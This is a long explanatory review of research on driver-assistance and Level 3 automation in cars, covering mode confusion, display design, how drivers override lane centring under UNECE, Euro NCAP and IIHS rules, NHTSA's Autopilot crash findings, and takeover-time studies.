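To study future automation on public roads, researchers often use the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person imitates the machine. In the Gothenburg study, one "wizard" drove from the back seat whenever the simulated Level 3 system was on, and a second controlled the prompts on the display. Level 3 was available for about eight minutes in each direction of a 45-minute drive. The researchers changed the display halfway through and randomized the order.

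In some of the 25 cases that Novakazi and colleagues counted as mode confusion, drivers let go of the wheel at Level 2 because they thought the system was hands-free. In the others, drivers kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road at Level 3, when they were free to stop supervising. Letting go of the wheel at Level 2 is much more dangerous. A driver who supervises at Level 3 loses some comfort but may respond faster if something goes wrong.

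The researchers also recorded 37 actions that were wrong or unnecessary, such as trying to switch on Level 3 where it was not available. Nineteen happened with the sparser display and 18 with the more explicit one. The clearer display may have made little difference because several drivers had read about automated cars in the media and expected the system to work in the city, despite the researchers' briefing.

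The 37 actions came from only five people, so the near-equal totals are weak evidence that the two displays worked equally well. The researchers judged that 24 of the 25 mode confusions came from a misunderstanding of what each system was for, but they acknowledge that their categories overlap and that they assigned each error to a single main cause. A human wizard may also drive more smoothly than a real Level 3 system and give participants a different impression of it.

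Confusion was also common in an earlier study on American roads. *Design for Perception* (Novakazi, 2023) describes a Wizard-of-Oz experiment in the San Francisco Bay Area with a car that offered Level 2 and a simulated Level 4. According to the Department for Transport, only 10% of participants correctly understood both the modes and who was responsible for what.

### Continuous feedback on limits

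A mode indicator changes only when the mode does, which may be too late. Continuous feedback, like a fuel gauge, lets the driver see a limit approaching. In Anna's car, a bar could shrink as the lane markings faded, giving her some warning before lane centring switched off.

Seppelt and Lee (2019), in *Keeping the driver in the loop*, tested displays for adaptive cruise control with 48 drivers in a simulator. Their first experiment compared ordinary warnings with continuous information about how the system was performing relative to its operating limits. Drivers with the continuous information relied on cruise control more appropriately, understood it better and more often responded to failures proactively. The second experiment compared a visual display, an auditory one and a combination of the two, and the combination performed best.

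This is stronger evidence than a rise in trust, because the drivers understood more and acted better. But it comes from a simulator and covers only one fairly simple feature. A system that also steers has more limits to show, and each addition to the display gives the driver more to look at and interpret.

Looking at the display takes the driver's eyes off the road, and at 100 km/h the car travels about 56 metres during a two-second glance. Seppelt and Lee point out that how much attention a display takes depends on how complex it is and whether it uses sight or sound. A sound that changes as the limit approaches could let Anna look at the display less often.

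Continuous feedback also works only for limits that the car can detect. If the camera mistakes a crack in the road for a lane marking, the bar in Anna's car may stay full while the car steers towards the verge. Drivers who have learned to rely on the bar might be slower to notice the mistake than drivers who have never had a bar, though Seppelt and Lee's experiments did not settle that.

### Displays of uncertainty

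Other displays show how confident the system is in what it has detected or is about to do. Evidence on how they affect trust is mixed. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) describes one study in which a simple humanlike symbol for uncertainty increased both situation awareness and trust. In another study, by Helldin and colleagues, the display used abstract bars, and drivers took control sooner but trusted the automation less.

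The fall in trust in the second study may have been a good result. Suppose drivers without an uncertainty display rate their trust at 8 out of 10 in both clear weather and fog, although the system is much less reliable in fog. With the display, they rate it at 8 in clear weather and 4 in fog. Their average trust falls from 8 to 6, but it now varies with the system's reliability. A tester who reported only the average would wrongly conclude that the display was harmful.

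Researchers evaluating a display like this need to compare drivers' trust when the system is reliable with their trust when it is not, and check whether drivers step in at the right times. Earlier takeovers are not always better, because a driver who takes over at the slightest sign of uncertainty gets little help from the system and may interrupt a manoeuvre it was handling well.

The form of the display may also matter, since an abstract bar can leave drivers unsure what the system is uncertain about. The message "lane markings unclear" could be more useful to Anna than a bar at 40%, because she would know to look at the road surface and have some idea of what may happen next.

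### Spoken explanations

A car can also explain its actions. In an early and influential study, *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) tested such explanations with 64 students in a simulator. The car braked automatically for obstacles, and the students did the rest of the driving. Shortly before it braked, one group heard what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), which the researchers called a "how" message. A second group heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both, and a fourth heard no message.

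Students who heard only what the car was doing drove worst, going over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both messages. The researchers suggest that the message "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they became passive even about steering, which was still their job.

However, the safest combination also gave drivers the most negative feelings. Koo and colleagues think two pieces of information at once were too much to take in. Messages with a reason, by contrast, made students rate the car as more intelligent, helpful and reliable. Drivers preferred the message "Obstacle ahead" on its own.

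The evidence that the messages affected driving is weaker than the study's influence suggests. The researchers compared six measures, including collisions and missed stop signs, and found a significant effect only on road-edge excursions. The reported test statistic for that effect corresponds to a p-value of about 0.011, which misses the threshold of about 0.008 that a strict correction for six comparisons would require. The researchers also measured how the students drove and felt but did not ask what they expected the car to do, so the students' understanding could only be inferred.

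Later research has mostly studied attitudes. *When2Talk* (2026) summarises studies in which people understood and trusted cars more when given reasons for an action than when given only a description of it, and in which speech made cars seem more humanlike. University of Michigan researchers found that explanations increased trust only if they came before the car acted, as Lionel Robert explains in DBusiness' *Report Trust in Autonomous Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing*. Explanations that drivers request from a conversational assistant raise further problems and need their own tests.

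An early explanation is more useful to Anna because she can't use one that comes after the bend. But the Michigan finding concerns trust, so it doesn't show whether early explanations also improve understanding. To test that, a researcher could stop the drive after each explanation and ask the driver what the car will do next.

### Showing what the car detects and plans

Visual explanations can run continuously and show both what the system has detected and the path it has planned. Wang and colleagues tested them during silent failures with 48 drivers in a moving simulator. The simulator had a head-up display, which places images over the view of the road. There were four equal groups of drivers. One group saw no additional information, one saw coloured boxes around the objects the system had detected, one saw a green line showing its planned path, and one saw both the boxes and the line.

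Each driver met six hazards that the system failed to handle, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. The only clue was a mismatch between the display and the road, such as a pedestrian with no box around them or a green line running straight through them. In Anna's car, a similar line would run off the road at the bend. To use this clue, the driver has to compare the display with the road and recognise that the system is wrong.

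The boxes raised drivers' ratings of their own awareness by 0.61 points on a scale that went up to 7. Showing the planned path raised trust by about 16 points, and showing it with the boxes raised trust by about 21, on a scale where scores ranged from 0 to 91. Drivers who saw both rated their awareness lower than those who saw only the boxes, and Wang and colleagues suspect that seeing both overloaded them.

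The increase in trust is worrying because drivers gave these ratings after events in which the system had failed. They may have rated the usefulness of the display as well as the system's driving, but being able to see a failing system's plans does not justify trusting it more. In another simulator study, *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), higher trust was associated with less attention to monitoring. A display that makes drivers feel better informed could therefore lead them to watch the road less.

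Drivers took over in about 85% of the events the researchers analysed, and the type of display made no significant difference. Lighting and the visibility of the hazard mattered far more. Drivers took over about a second earlier when the hazard was in plain view than when something hid it at first. But the experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit from the displays. The researchers calculated that it had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

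Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the displays helped indirectly, by increasing awareness. They based this on a mediation analysis, which separates the effect a display has by changing awareness from its other effects. For the boxes, the display's effect on awareness was 0.840 and awareness's effect on takeover success was 0.512, so the indirect effect was their product, 0.43. The remaining direct effect was close to zero.

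For the planned path, the same calculation gives an indirect effect of +0.33, but the estimated direct effect was −0.34. The two cancel out, so there is no sign that the planned path made drivers more successful overall. (The direct effect was too uncertain to be significant, so this isn't evidence of harm either.)

Drivers also rated their awareness after each event, so those who had taken over in time may have rated themselves higher because they had succeeded. That would produce the same link between awareness and success even if awareness had no effect. A SAGAT-style freeze just before the hazard would avoid this problem but interrupt the event. However, Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which projecting the planned path onto the windscreen improved takeovers in silent failures, so the idea deserves a larger test.

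### When an explanation is wrong

A car can also give a wrong explanation while driving correctly. In an online study, *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people videos of a simulated car that always drove correctly. Each person saw nine scenes, each in three versions that differed only in what the car announced. In one scene, the accurate version was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." In the second version, the car gave the wrong reason, a cyclist. In the third, it also gave the wrong action, announcing that it was merging right.

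| Average result | Accurate | Wrong "why" | Wrong "what" and "why" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Comfort in relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Preferred relying on the car to taking control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

People lost confidence in the driving although it was identical in all three versions. Their reaction may have been reasonable, because a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may make a more serious mistake later. Confidence fell further when the car announced an action that would have caused a crash.

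Participants had a good chance of catching the errors because the pedestrian was in plain view and they saw the same scene three times. They were also mostly young, watching from home, and rating a car they could not control. The experiment therefore shows how people judge a car when they notice a wrong explanation, but not how often drivers would notice one in traffic or what they would do about it.

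An error that goes unnoticed could be more dangerous. Kaufman and colleagues cite a study by Cabitza and colleagues of explainable AI outside driving, in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system. If Anna's car announced "Lane centring active" after the camera had lost the markings, she would have more reason to hold her false belief than if the car had given no message. Her trust, her satisfaction and her sense that she understood the car might all stay high until the bend. A test of explanations should therefore include some wrong ones, and record whether drivers notice them and what they do next.

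### More information or fewer modes?

The usual response to mode confusion is a better display. Seppelt and Lee's results support this, at least for a single feature whose limits the car can measure. Drivers cannot tell what state the automation is in from the road alone, and a small grey icon was not enough for Anna.

Others want to simplify the system itself. Seppelt and Victor set out two options: keep Levels 2 and 3 and make them work as well as possible, or advise against Level 3 and offer only shared and delegated driving. In shared driving, the driver understands that they are in control and responsible. In delegated driving, nobody expects the driver to step in if the system cannot handle a situation. The second option would remove the awkward middle state in which drivers may stop supervising but must remain available.

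Novakazi argues that drivers understand less as the number of modes grows, and cites a survey in which people could tell driver assistance from full automation but struggled with the levels in between. Novakazi also cites a simulator study which found that confusion was a particular problem during transitions between modes. If so, having fewer modes would help partly because there would be fewer transitions. A 2021 literature review that Novakazi refers to had conflicting results on whether displays help drivers through transitions.

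The Gothenburg study shows that confusion can persist after a redesign, and people who say better displays are not enough often have this kind of evidence in mind. But every participant had the same modes, so the study cannot show that fewer modes would have reduced the confusion. The Bay Area study gives the other side reason for caution, because most participants misunderstood its Level 2 and Level 4 modes even though these were close to shared and delegated driving.

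No experiment described here varied the number of modes and the quality of the display separately, so the results can't separate the two explanations. A researcher could give some drivers a car with only Level 2 and others a car with Levels 2 and 3, and give half of each group a sparse display and half a detailed one. All the drivers would then face the same unannounced loss of lane centring on a bend while Level 2 was on. If the detailed display helped both groups equally, the case for more information would be stronger. If drivers with only Level 2 did better whichever display they had, that would favour fewer modes. The researcher would have to measure how accurately drivers predicted the car's behaviour and how well they steered, because trust ratings could rise in all four groups without anyone steering more safely.

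Having fewer modes can also mean fewer partial failures. Anna's car stopped steering but kept its cruise control on, so driving felt almost the same as before. If both had switched off together, the car would have started to slow, and she might have noticed that before she noticed any icon. But slowing unexpectedly on a motorway could surprise the driver behind, so this simpler design would need its own test in traffic.

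## Can drivers override the system when they want to?

A Level 2 system has to give way when the driver brakes, accelerates or steers firmly enough, and test laboratories can measure how readily it does. It is much less certain that drivers know when to override the system, which control to use and what the car will do once they let go. Few researchers have tested this directly, and some of the most useful evidence comes from crash records.

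### The international rules

Under UNECE's Regulation 171, drivers must be able to override a Level 2 system safely at any time with the brake, accelerator, steering or transmission, and to switch it off. The system may stay active during an override as long as the driver's input has priority.

What happens afterwards depends on the control. These are the rules in the regulation's original text:

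| Driver's action | What overrides the system | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | Braking harder than the system | Speed control stays off until the driver takes a separate action |
| Accelerating | Accelerating harder than the system | Speed control resumes by itself |
| Steering | A steering input, with a necessary effort of no more than 50 newtons (N) | Not specified |

Fifty newtons is roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag of potatoes. Engineers often measure steering effort as torque, which is the force multiplied by its distance from the centre of the wheel. At the rim of a wheel with a 19 cm radius, 50 N produces a torque of 50 × 0.19 = 9.5 newton metres (Nm). Most drivers could apply that much torque, but it is a lot for a small correction at motorway speed.

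Drivers can be misled when speed control resumes by itself after they accelerate but not after they brake. Suppose Anna accelerates past a slow van and then lifts her foot, and speed control resumes. Later she brakes to let a lorry merge and lifts her foot again. She has good reason to expect the car to keep its distance from the lorry, but it will not, because speed control stays off after braking.

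Even when the system resumes automatically, it does so at its current maximum speed, which the car reduces when it detects a lower speed limit. If she passed a sign for a lower limit while overtaking the van, the car may slow down more than she expects.

The regulation lets carmakers choose whether, when the driver steers, lane centring keeps working alongside them, pauses and then resumes, or switches off. Two approved cars can therefore respond differently to the same turn of the wheel. Carmakers must explain to owners how to override the system, but UNECE acknowledges that it cannot guarantee that drivers will read or understand the explanation.

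Carmakers must also design the system so that drivers have enough time to react and intervene safely during a manoeuvre. The rule does not specify a reaction time. A realistic figure would have to come from tests with ordinary drivers, including some who are not expecting to intervene.

### Euro NCAP's steering tests

Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars safety star ratings, also grades assisted driving. Its *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) awards up to 25 points for "Driving Collaboration", which is how the car responds when the driver steers without indicating. Five of the points are for the effort needed to steer, and 20 are for what lane centring does during and after the manoeuvre.

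The pothole test imitates a driver steering round an obstacle within the lane. The laboratory drives the car at 72 km/h in a lane 3.5 metres wide, with adaptive cruise control and lane centring on. The steering wheel then turns smoothly to one side, then to the other, and back to the middle in four seconds, just far enough to bring the car within about 15 cm of the edge of the lane. The laboratory records the highest torque during the first two seconds, averages it over three runs, and repeats the test with lane centring off.

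The partial lane-change test follows the same procedure, but the car goes about 50 cm over the line. For each test, the laboratory calculates how much lane centring adds to the torque. If the peak is 2.4 Nm with lane centring off and 3.5 Nm with it on, the increase is:

(3.5 − 2.4) ÷ 2.4 = 0.46, or 46%

A car gets five points if the torque increases by up to 33%, three if it increases by 33% to 67%, one if it increases by 67% to 100%, and none if it more than doubles. The 46% increase therefore gets three points, unless the other test gives a worse result, because only the worse result counts. However, a car that needs no more than 2.5 Nm with lane centring on gets all five points whatever the increase.

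This combination of rules has some odd effects, which four invented cars can illustrate:

| | Torque, lane centring off | Torque, lane centring on | Increase | Points for effort | Can earn the other 20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 2.4 Nm | 3.5 Nm | 46% | 3 | Yes |
| Car B | 1.2 Nm | 2.5 Nm | 108% | 5 | Yes |
| Car C | 1.2 Nm | 2.6 Nm | 117% | 0 | Yes |
| Car D | 4.0 Nm | 5.2 Nm | 30% | 5 | No |

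Cars B and C would probably feel the same to a driver, but one gets full marks for steering effort and the other gets none. Car D takes the most effort to steer and still gets all five points, because its steering is heavy even without assistance. It misses the other 20 because only cars that need less than 5 Nm can get them. On a wheel with a 19 cm radius, 5 Nm is a force of about 26 N, roughly half of what the UN regulation allows.

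To earn the 20 points, a car must also meet three conditions:

1. Lane centring keeps assisting throughout the pothole manoeuvre.
2. If it pauses during the partial lane change, it resumes automatically once the car is back in its original lane.
3. It pauses during a full lane change and resumes automatically in the new lane.

Car A could therefore score 23 out of 25. A car whose lane centring switches off for good whenever the driver steers could score no more than five, however light its steering. (A score below half also costs the car its driver-monitoring points in the main star rating.)

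The steering movement is the same every time, so the laboratory can compare cars fairly. But the test begins with the wheel already turning. Anna would first have to see the pothole and decide that the car would not avoid it. If she felt the wheel resist, she might also stop turning it, thinking that the car had a reason to stay where it was.

### The IIHS test

In the US, IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024) calls for "cooperative steering", in which the driver and lane centring steer together. A human driver tests this on a straight road. Once lane centring has been active for at least five seconds, the driver gently moves the car to one side of the lane. The wheels on that side must stay within 30 cm of the line, without touching it, for at least five seconds. The driver then lets go of the wheel, with hands ready, and waits to see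 whether the car holds its position or returns to the centre.

A car earns a "good" rating if lane centring stays active throughout. It earns "acceptable" if lane centring pauses but resumes within three seconds of the driver's last input, and the car clearly signals the change. Without a clear signal, the rating is "marginal". A car rates "poor" if the driver has to switch lane centring back on. IIHS runs the test three times and uses the worst result.

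The difference between "acceptable" and "marginal" comes close to testing whether drivers understand the system. But the test driver knows what is about to happen and announces each step on video, and IIHS uses the recording to time any change. A driver watching a lorry may not understand a message that is clear to people who are looking for it.

### What owners expect when they steer

IIHS wants lane centring to stay on because a system that switches off whenever the driver steers may discourage drivers from steering at all. *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in a survey of 1,260 American owners who regularly used Level 2 systems. The Ford and Nissan systems in the study kept lane centring on when the driver steered within the lane, while the Tesla and General Motors (GM) systems stopped it. Tesla drivers then had to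 switch it on again, but GM's system could resume once the driver returned to the centre of the lane.

The owners first watched a film of a car moving from one side of its lane to the other, and said how their own system would respond. In all four groups, most thought lane centring would stay on, and few thought it would switch off completely. Most Tesla and GM owners were therefore wrong about a basic effect of turning the wheel. They were experienced users who had already passed a test on finding information in the dashboard display, which another 1,491 people failed, so less experienced drivers may well do worse.

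Ford and Nissan owners were mostly right, but the four groups gave such similar answers that many people may have assumed that assistance stays on rather than learned how their own cars worked. Mueller and colleagues take this as a sign that cooperative steering is intuitive. It also means that a carmaker that chooses another design has to correct an assumption most drivers hold.

The owners then watched films of a car like their own overtaking a pickup truck with a trailer, and said what they would do. In one film the pickup drove steadily along the lane line. In another it weaved in and out of its lane first. These were the answers for the weaving pickup:

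| | Tesla | GM | Ford | Nissan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane centring stays on when the driver steers | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Would have no hands on the wheel | 9% | 11% | 7% | 3% |
| Would steer to one side of the lane, with the system on | 33% | 33% | 44% | 41% |
| Would pass and steer to one side, driving without the system | 48% | 45% | 43% | 54% |

Owners of the cooperative systems were 48% less likely to say they would have no hands on the wheel (95% confidence interval 22% to 67%), after adjustment for how often people drove hands-free in general. They were also 29% more likely to say they would steer to one side (12% to 46%), after adjustment for what they would do without the system. On an empty road, the two groups were equally willing to drive hands-free.

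The 48% difference is a gap of about five percentage points, between roughly 10% of one group and 5% of the other. The pattern also holds between similar cars, which is reassuring. GM and Ford both allow hands-free driving on some roads, and fewer Ford owners than GM owners would have had no hands on the wheel. The same was true of Nissan owners compared with Tesla owners, whose cars both require hands on the wheel.

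The steering answers are less consistent. Ford owners were about as willing to steer to one side with the system on as without it. With the system on, the share willing to do so was 13 percentage points lower among Nissan owners, 15 points lower among Tesla owners and 12 points lower among GM owners. The two questions offered slightly different choices, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that something about Ford's system or its owners explains part of the result.

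In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), Mueller offers the plausible explanation that drivers tire of switching the system back on. But people choose their cars, and two makes in each group are too few to separate the effect of the steering from other differences between the cars. The survey also showed people a film and recorded what they said they would do, without testing them at the wheel. It did not cover resistance in the steering, which makes some drivers complain that the car is fighting them.

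### Overriding by accident

Drivers can also override a system without meaning to. The largest collection of such cases comes from the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, which investigated crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. Autopilot combines adaptive cruise control with a lane-centring feature called Autosteer. If the driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autosteer switched off but cruise control stayed on, leaving the driver in the same position as Anna at the roadworks.

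NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 reported crashes, of which 467 were relevant and had enough data to assess. In 111 of those, almost a quarter, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off Autosteer. Investigators studied 55 of the 111 in detail, and in 43 of those 55 the crash happened less than five seconds after the override, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). They recorded no deaths in the 111 crashes.

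Five seconds is very little time for a driver to notice that the car has stopped steering, work out why and correct its path. The IIHS survey suggests one reason drivers might not notice. If most Tesla owners believe Autosteer stays on when they turn the wheel, they have no reason to check the display afterwards. But nobody asked the drivers in these crashes what they believed, and NHTSA attributes the crashes mainly to inattention combined with the system's design.

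The investigators also had to infer from vehicle data and other records that each override was unintended. Their count doesn't show how often accidental overrides happen, because most probably end with the driver steering back into the lane and go unreported. Some crashes are also missing, because Tesla generally receives data automatically only when an airbag or similar device has fired. NHTSA found that the rival systems it tested paused lane centring when the driver steered and resumed it afterwards, but it did not publish a comparable crash count for them. The figures show that accidental override can lead to crashes, but not how much safer the other designs are.

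### Resuming without the driver noticing

A system that resumes by itself avoids leaving the driver without steering assistance, but it can start steering when the driver doesn't expect it. Suppose Anna moves to the left of her lane to give a lorry more room, and lane centring pauses. She keeps a light hold on the wheel, thinking she is now steering alone. Two seconds after her last input, lane centring resumes and moves the car back towards the lorry.

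Carmakers can defend switching lane centring off on these grounds, because the driver then always has to turn it back on deliberately. This argument depends on drivers knowing that it has switched off, and the survey gives good reason to doubt that they do.

The rating bodies give less attention to the return of assistance than to its loss. Euro NCAP gives points for a sound or vibration when assistance decreases, but expects only a visual signal when it increases. A car could therefore score full marks even if only an icon changes when it resumes steering. IIHS does reward clear communication of both increases and decreases, as far as its staff can judge it.

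Regulators and testers are more cautious when the car is standing still. Under the UN regulation, a car that has stopped after automatic emergency braking must not move off again without input from the driver. In one IIHS test, the car has stopped behind another in traffic. The test driver looks down at the middle of the steering wheel, and after at least 10 seconds the car in front pulls away. To pass, the test car must stay where it is. In a second test, the driver looks ahead and the stop lasts two minutes, but the car must still not move until the driver takes a deliberate action.

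These tests show whether the car resumes lane centring, but researchers would need to test ordinary drivers to find out whether people notice. They could let drivers steer round an obstacle, wait until lane centring has resumed, and then ask who is steering. Neither the IIHS survey nor NHTSA's investigation measured this, so there is no good estimate of how often drivers fail to notice that the system is steering again.

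### What a test with drivers would add

A test of whether drivers can override the system should include a surprise. If the researcher tells Anna to steer round an object, the test shows only that she can turn the wheel. On a closed track, the researcher could instead put a soft object in her lane, just beyond a crest, without telling her. The system would not react or sound a takeover request.

The researcher should record when the driver first looks at the object, when she first moves a hand or foot, and when her input changes the car's path. Suppose she looks at the object four seconds before reaching it, moves her foot to the brake a second later, and presses the pedal only in the last second. She waited about two seconds to see whether the car would brake. Another driver might brake at the same moment after seeing the object only just in time. Both braked late, but better knowledge of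 the system's limits might have helped only the first driver, because she hesitated.

Crash records show late reactions but cannot separate these causes as well. NHTSA examined 109 Autopilot crashes in which the car hit something ahead and the data showed how long the hazard had been in view. In 59 of them, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact, and 78% did not steer or steered equally late. Some may have been looking elsewhere, and others may have been watching and expecting the car to act. These figures exclude drivers who overrode the system in time to avoid a crash, so the 82% does not describe Autopilot users in general.

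The effect of an override also depends on which control the driver uses. In all four systems in the IIHS survey, pressing the accelerator overrides the system only until the driver releases it, while pressing the brake switches off all of the system's support. A driver who taps the brake to drop back from a lorry therefore also loses lane centring. The survey had no question about whether owners knew this. In a user test, the researcher could compare the control each driver used with what the driver wanted to happen, then ask the driver which functions were still on.

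Drivers can also be wrong to override. Suppose Anna's car slows for a motorcyclist hidden from her by a van. She thinks the car has braked for nothing and presses the accelerator, and the system has to stop braking. A test that includes only cases where the system is wrong would miss this error and give the best score to drivers who override everything.

The hit and false-alarm rates used for questionnaires would work here too. Suppose drivers of one car override nine out of 10 wrong actions and six out of 10 correct ones, while drivers of another car override eight out of 10 wrong actions and one out of 10 correct ones. The second group is much better at telling when the car needs correcting. Its d' is 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12, compared with 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03 for the first group. The first group would look better if we counted only how often drivers override wrong actions.

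Simulator experiments with silent failures, such as those by the AAA Foundation and by Wang and colleagues, answer part of this question. But drivers in those experiments did not face a comparable set of correct but puzzling actions, so the results cannot show how often people would overrule a car that was right.

### Easy to override, easy to switch off

If a small force on the wheel is enough to switch lane centring off, drivers can take control easily, but they can also do it with a knee or while reaching for a drink. Requiring more force prevents some of these accidents and makes deliberate steering harder. An example with invented numbers shows the choice a designer faces:

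| Torque that switches lane centring off | Accidental nudges that do so, out of 1,000 | Deliberate corrections that fail at first, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Nm | 200 | 0 |
| 3 Nm | 5 | 15 |

Neither setting is clearly better. The 15 failed corrections might include one made to avoid a cyclist, and any of the 200 accidental nudges could come just before a bend. Autopilot seems to have had both problems. NHTSA found that it resisted the driver's steering, unlike the rival systems, and then switched Autosteer off once the driver overcame the resistance.

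The designer can avoid much of this trade-off by letting the driver steer without switching anything off. If Anna nudges the wheel by accident, the car drifts slightly and lane centring brings it back. Some carmakers also make the wheel resist at first, then ease off quickly as the driver keeps turning. But Mueller and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how best to set the resistance so that drivers feel the car is cooperating with them.

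In shared control, the driver and the automation do the same task at the same time, whereas in traded control they take turns. In the form of shared control most relevant to cars, the driver feels the automation's steering as a gentle torque on the wheel and can push against it. Supporters of shared control want to keep drivers involved so that they can catch the automation's errors when it suddenly reaches a limit.

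There is little evidence for either shared or traded control. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) could point to only a few studies that tested the two side by side, but they cite a review of 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over from Level 3 systems. One of the three argues for shared steering and another for traded control, but all three agree that traded control works better in simple surroundings and shared control in moderately complex ones. That conclusion comes from a debate about existing research, and a carmaker could not use it to set a steering wheel's resistance. An earlier paper by de Winter and Dodou found that sharing control improved driving only slightly compared with driving unaided.

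Another approach is to accept that accidental overrides will happen and make them easier to notice. As part of a recall in December 2023, Tesla added an optional setting that lets drivers start Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk. According to NHTSA, when that setting is on, an accidental steering override switches off cruise control as well as Autosteer. The driver should then feel the car begin to slow. But the change does not help owners who leave the setting off. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), into whether the recall had done enough about misuse and mode confusion.

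## What do takeover studies show about drivers who are asked to resume control?

When an automated car asks its driver to take over, most drivers in experiments steer or brake within about three seconds. They take much longer to watch the road and steer as they normally would. Most of the evidence is average times from simulators, where drivers knew they would eventually have to take over. Averages are a poor guide to how long the slowest drivers take, and those drivers are the most likely to crash.

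### A typical experiment

Suppose Anna takes part in one of these studies. She sits in a simulator, and a researcher shows her how to switch a Level 3 system on and off. The car then drives itself along a motorway at 120 km/h while she plays a game on a tablet. After several minutes, a chime sounds and a red symbol appears on the dashboard. Two crashed cars are blocking her lane 233 metres ahead, which gives her a time budget of seven seconds. She puts the tablet down, looks up, takes the wheel and changes lanes.

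In *Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers*, McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues (2019) reviewed 83 articles on takeovers and found that the most common time budget, the time drivers were given to resume control, was seven seconds. Most takeover requests combined a sound with a visual signal. Researchers in these studies usually varied one or two conditions, such as the time budget, the side task or the traffic, and compared how drivers responded.

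Some takeovers are much less urgent. A car approaching its motorway exit can issue a takeover request well in advance, so the driver can resume control at their own pace. *When there is no rush to take over* describes a test of multi-stage requests for this situation.

### Takeover time and takeover quality

Takeover time usually runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate input. Researchers commonly stop the clock when the driver has turned the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal by more than 10%. Others stop it when the driver's hands reach the wheel, or when the driver presses a button to switch the system off. The choice matters, as an invented record of Anna's takeover shows:

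| Time after the request | What Anna does |
|---|---|
| 0.8 s | Looks up from the tablet |
| 1.9 s | Puts her hands on the wheel |
| 2.6 s | Presses the brake pedal by more than 10% |
| 4.5 s | Checks her mirror |
| 5.5 s | Starts to change lanes |
| 20 s | Is driving steadily in the new lane |

Her takeover time is 2.6 seconds by the usual definition and 1.9 seconds if timing stops when her hands reach the wheel. The second definition could also count the two Gothenburg drivers as having taken over, although they only shifted their hands on the wheel and didn't take control.

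Takeover quality is how well the person drives after resuming control. Researchers measure it in many ways, which McDonald and colleagues say makes results hard to combine. These are four of the main ones:

| Measure | Meaning | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | How many drivers hit something | Usually too few to compare groups |
| Minimum time to collision | The shortest time to impact at any point, if both vehicles had kept their speed | Can look good because the driver braked violently |
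| Lane deviation | How far the car strays or wanders in its lane | A deliberate lane change also moves the car sideways |
| Time to stabilise | How long the driver takes to return to steady driving | Depends on what the researcher counts as steady |

Time to collision is the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. If Anna is 40 metres from the wreck and approaching it at 20 metres per second, her time to collision is two seconds.

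Drivers can take hold of the controls long before they are driving steadily. In a 2014 experiment by Merat and colleagues, described by McDonald and colleagues, the automation switched off after drivers had looked away from the road for 10 seconds. The drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control and about 40 seconds to stabilise it. They received no ordinary takeover request, so these times may be too long for announced takeovers. But drivers did receive a request in an on-road study by Linda Pipkorn at Chalmers University of Technology, and they still took 15 seconds to return to the level of attention to the road ahead seen in manual driving. Some looked at the instrument panel first.

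A fast response can be a bad sign. Drivers who have little time or a heavy mental load sometimes respond quickly by braking or swerving hard, and a researcher who measured only takeover time would rate their performance as excellent.

Side tasks also affect how well drivers take over. In the studies that McDonald and colleagues reviewed, drivers who had been busy with another task came closer to a collision, wandered more in their lane and tended to brake rather than steer. In heavy traffic they crashed more often. Holding a device made several of these effects worse. It is unclear how much of this comes from poor decisions and how much from starting late, since a driver who starts a second late has less room and must brake harder even with perfect judgement. To separate the two, a researcher could compare busy and idle drivers who first braked at the same moment, though the two groups may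 differ in other ways.

### What makes drivers faster or slower

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest analysis of takeover times. It covers 520 average times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and only five used real cars.

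Zhang and colleagues analysed the data in three ways. They first took experiments that compared two conditions, such as a request with and without a sound, and averaged the differences in seconds. This gives the best evidence of cause because other conditions stayed the same within each comparison. They then correlated the 520 averages with 18 features of the studies, which uses more data but mixes studies that differ in several ways at once. Finally, they fitted a statistical model to estimate the effect of each feature with the others held constant, allowing for longer overall times in some studies.

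| Condition | Average difference within studies | Correlation across studies | Difference in the model, around a baseline of 2.15 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time or less urgency | +1.35 s | +0.44 | +1.28 s |
| A device in the driver's hand | +1.33 s | +0.30 | +0.56 s |
| A visual side task | +0.29 s | +0.13 | +0.20 s |
| Other traffic to consider | +0.49 s | +0.08 | +0.43 s |
| A request with a sound | −1.41 s | +0.12 | −0.51 s |

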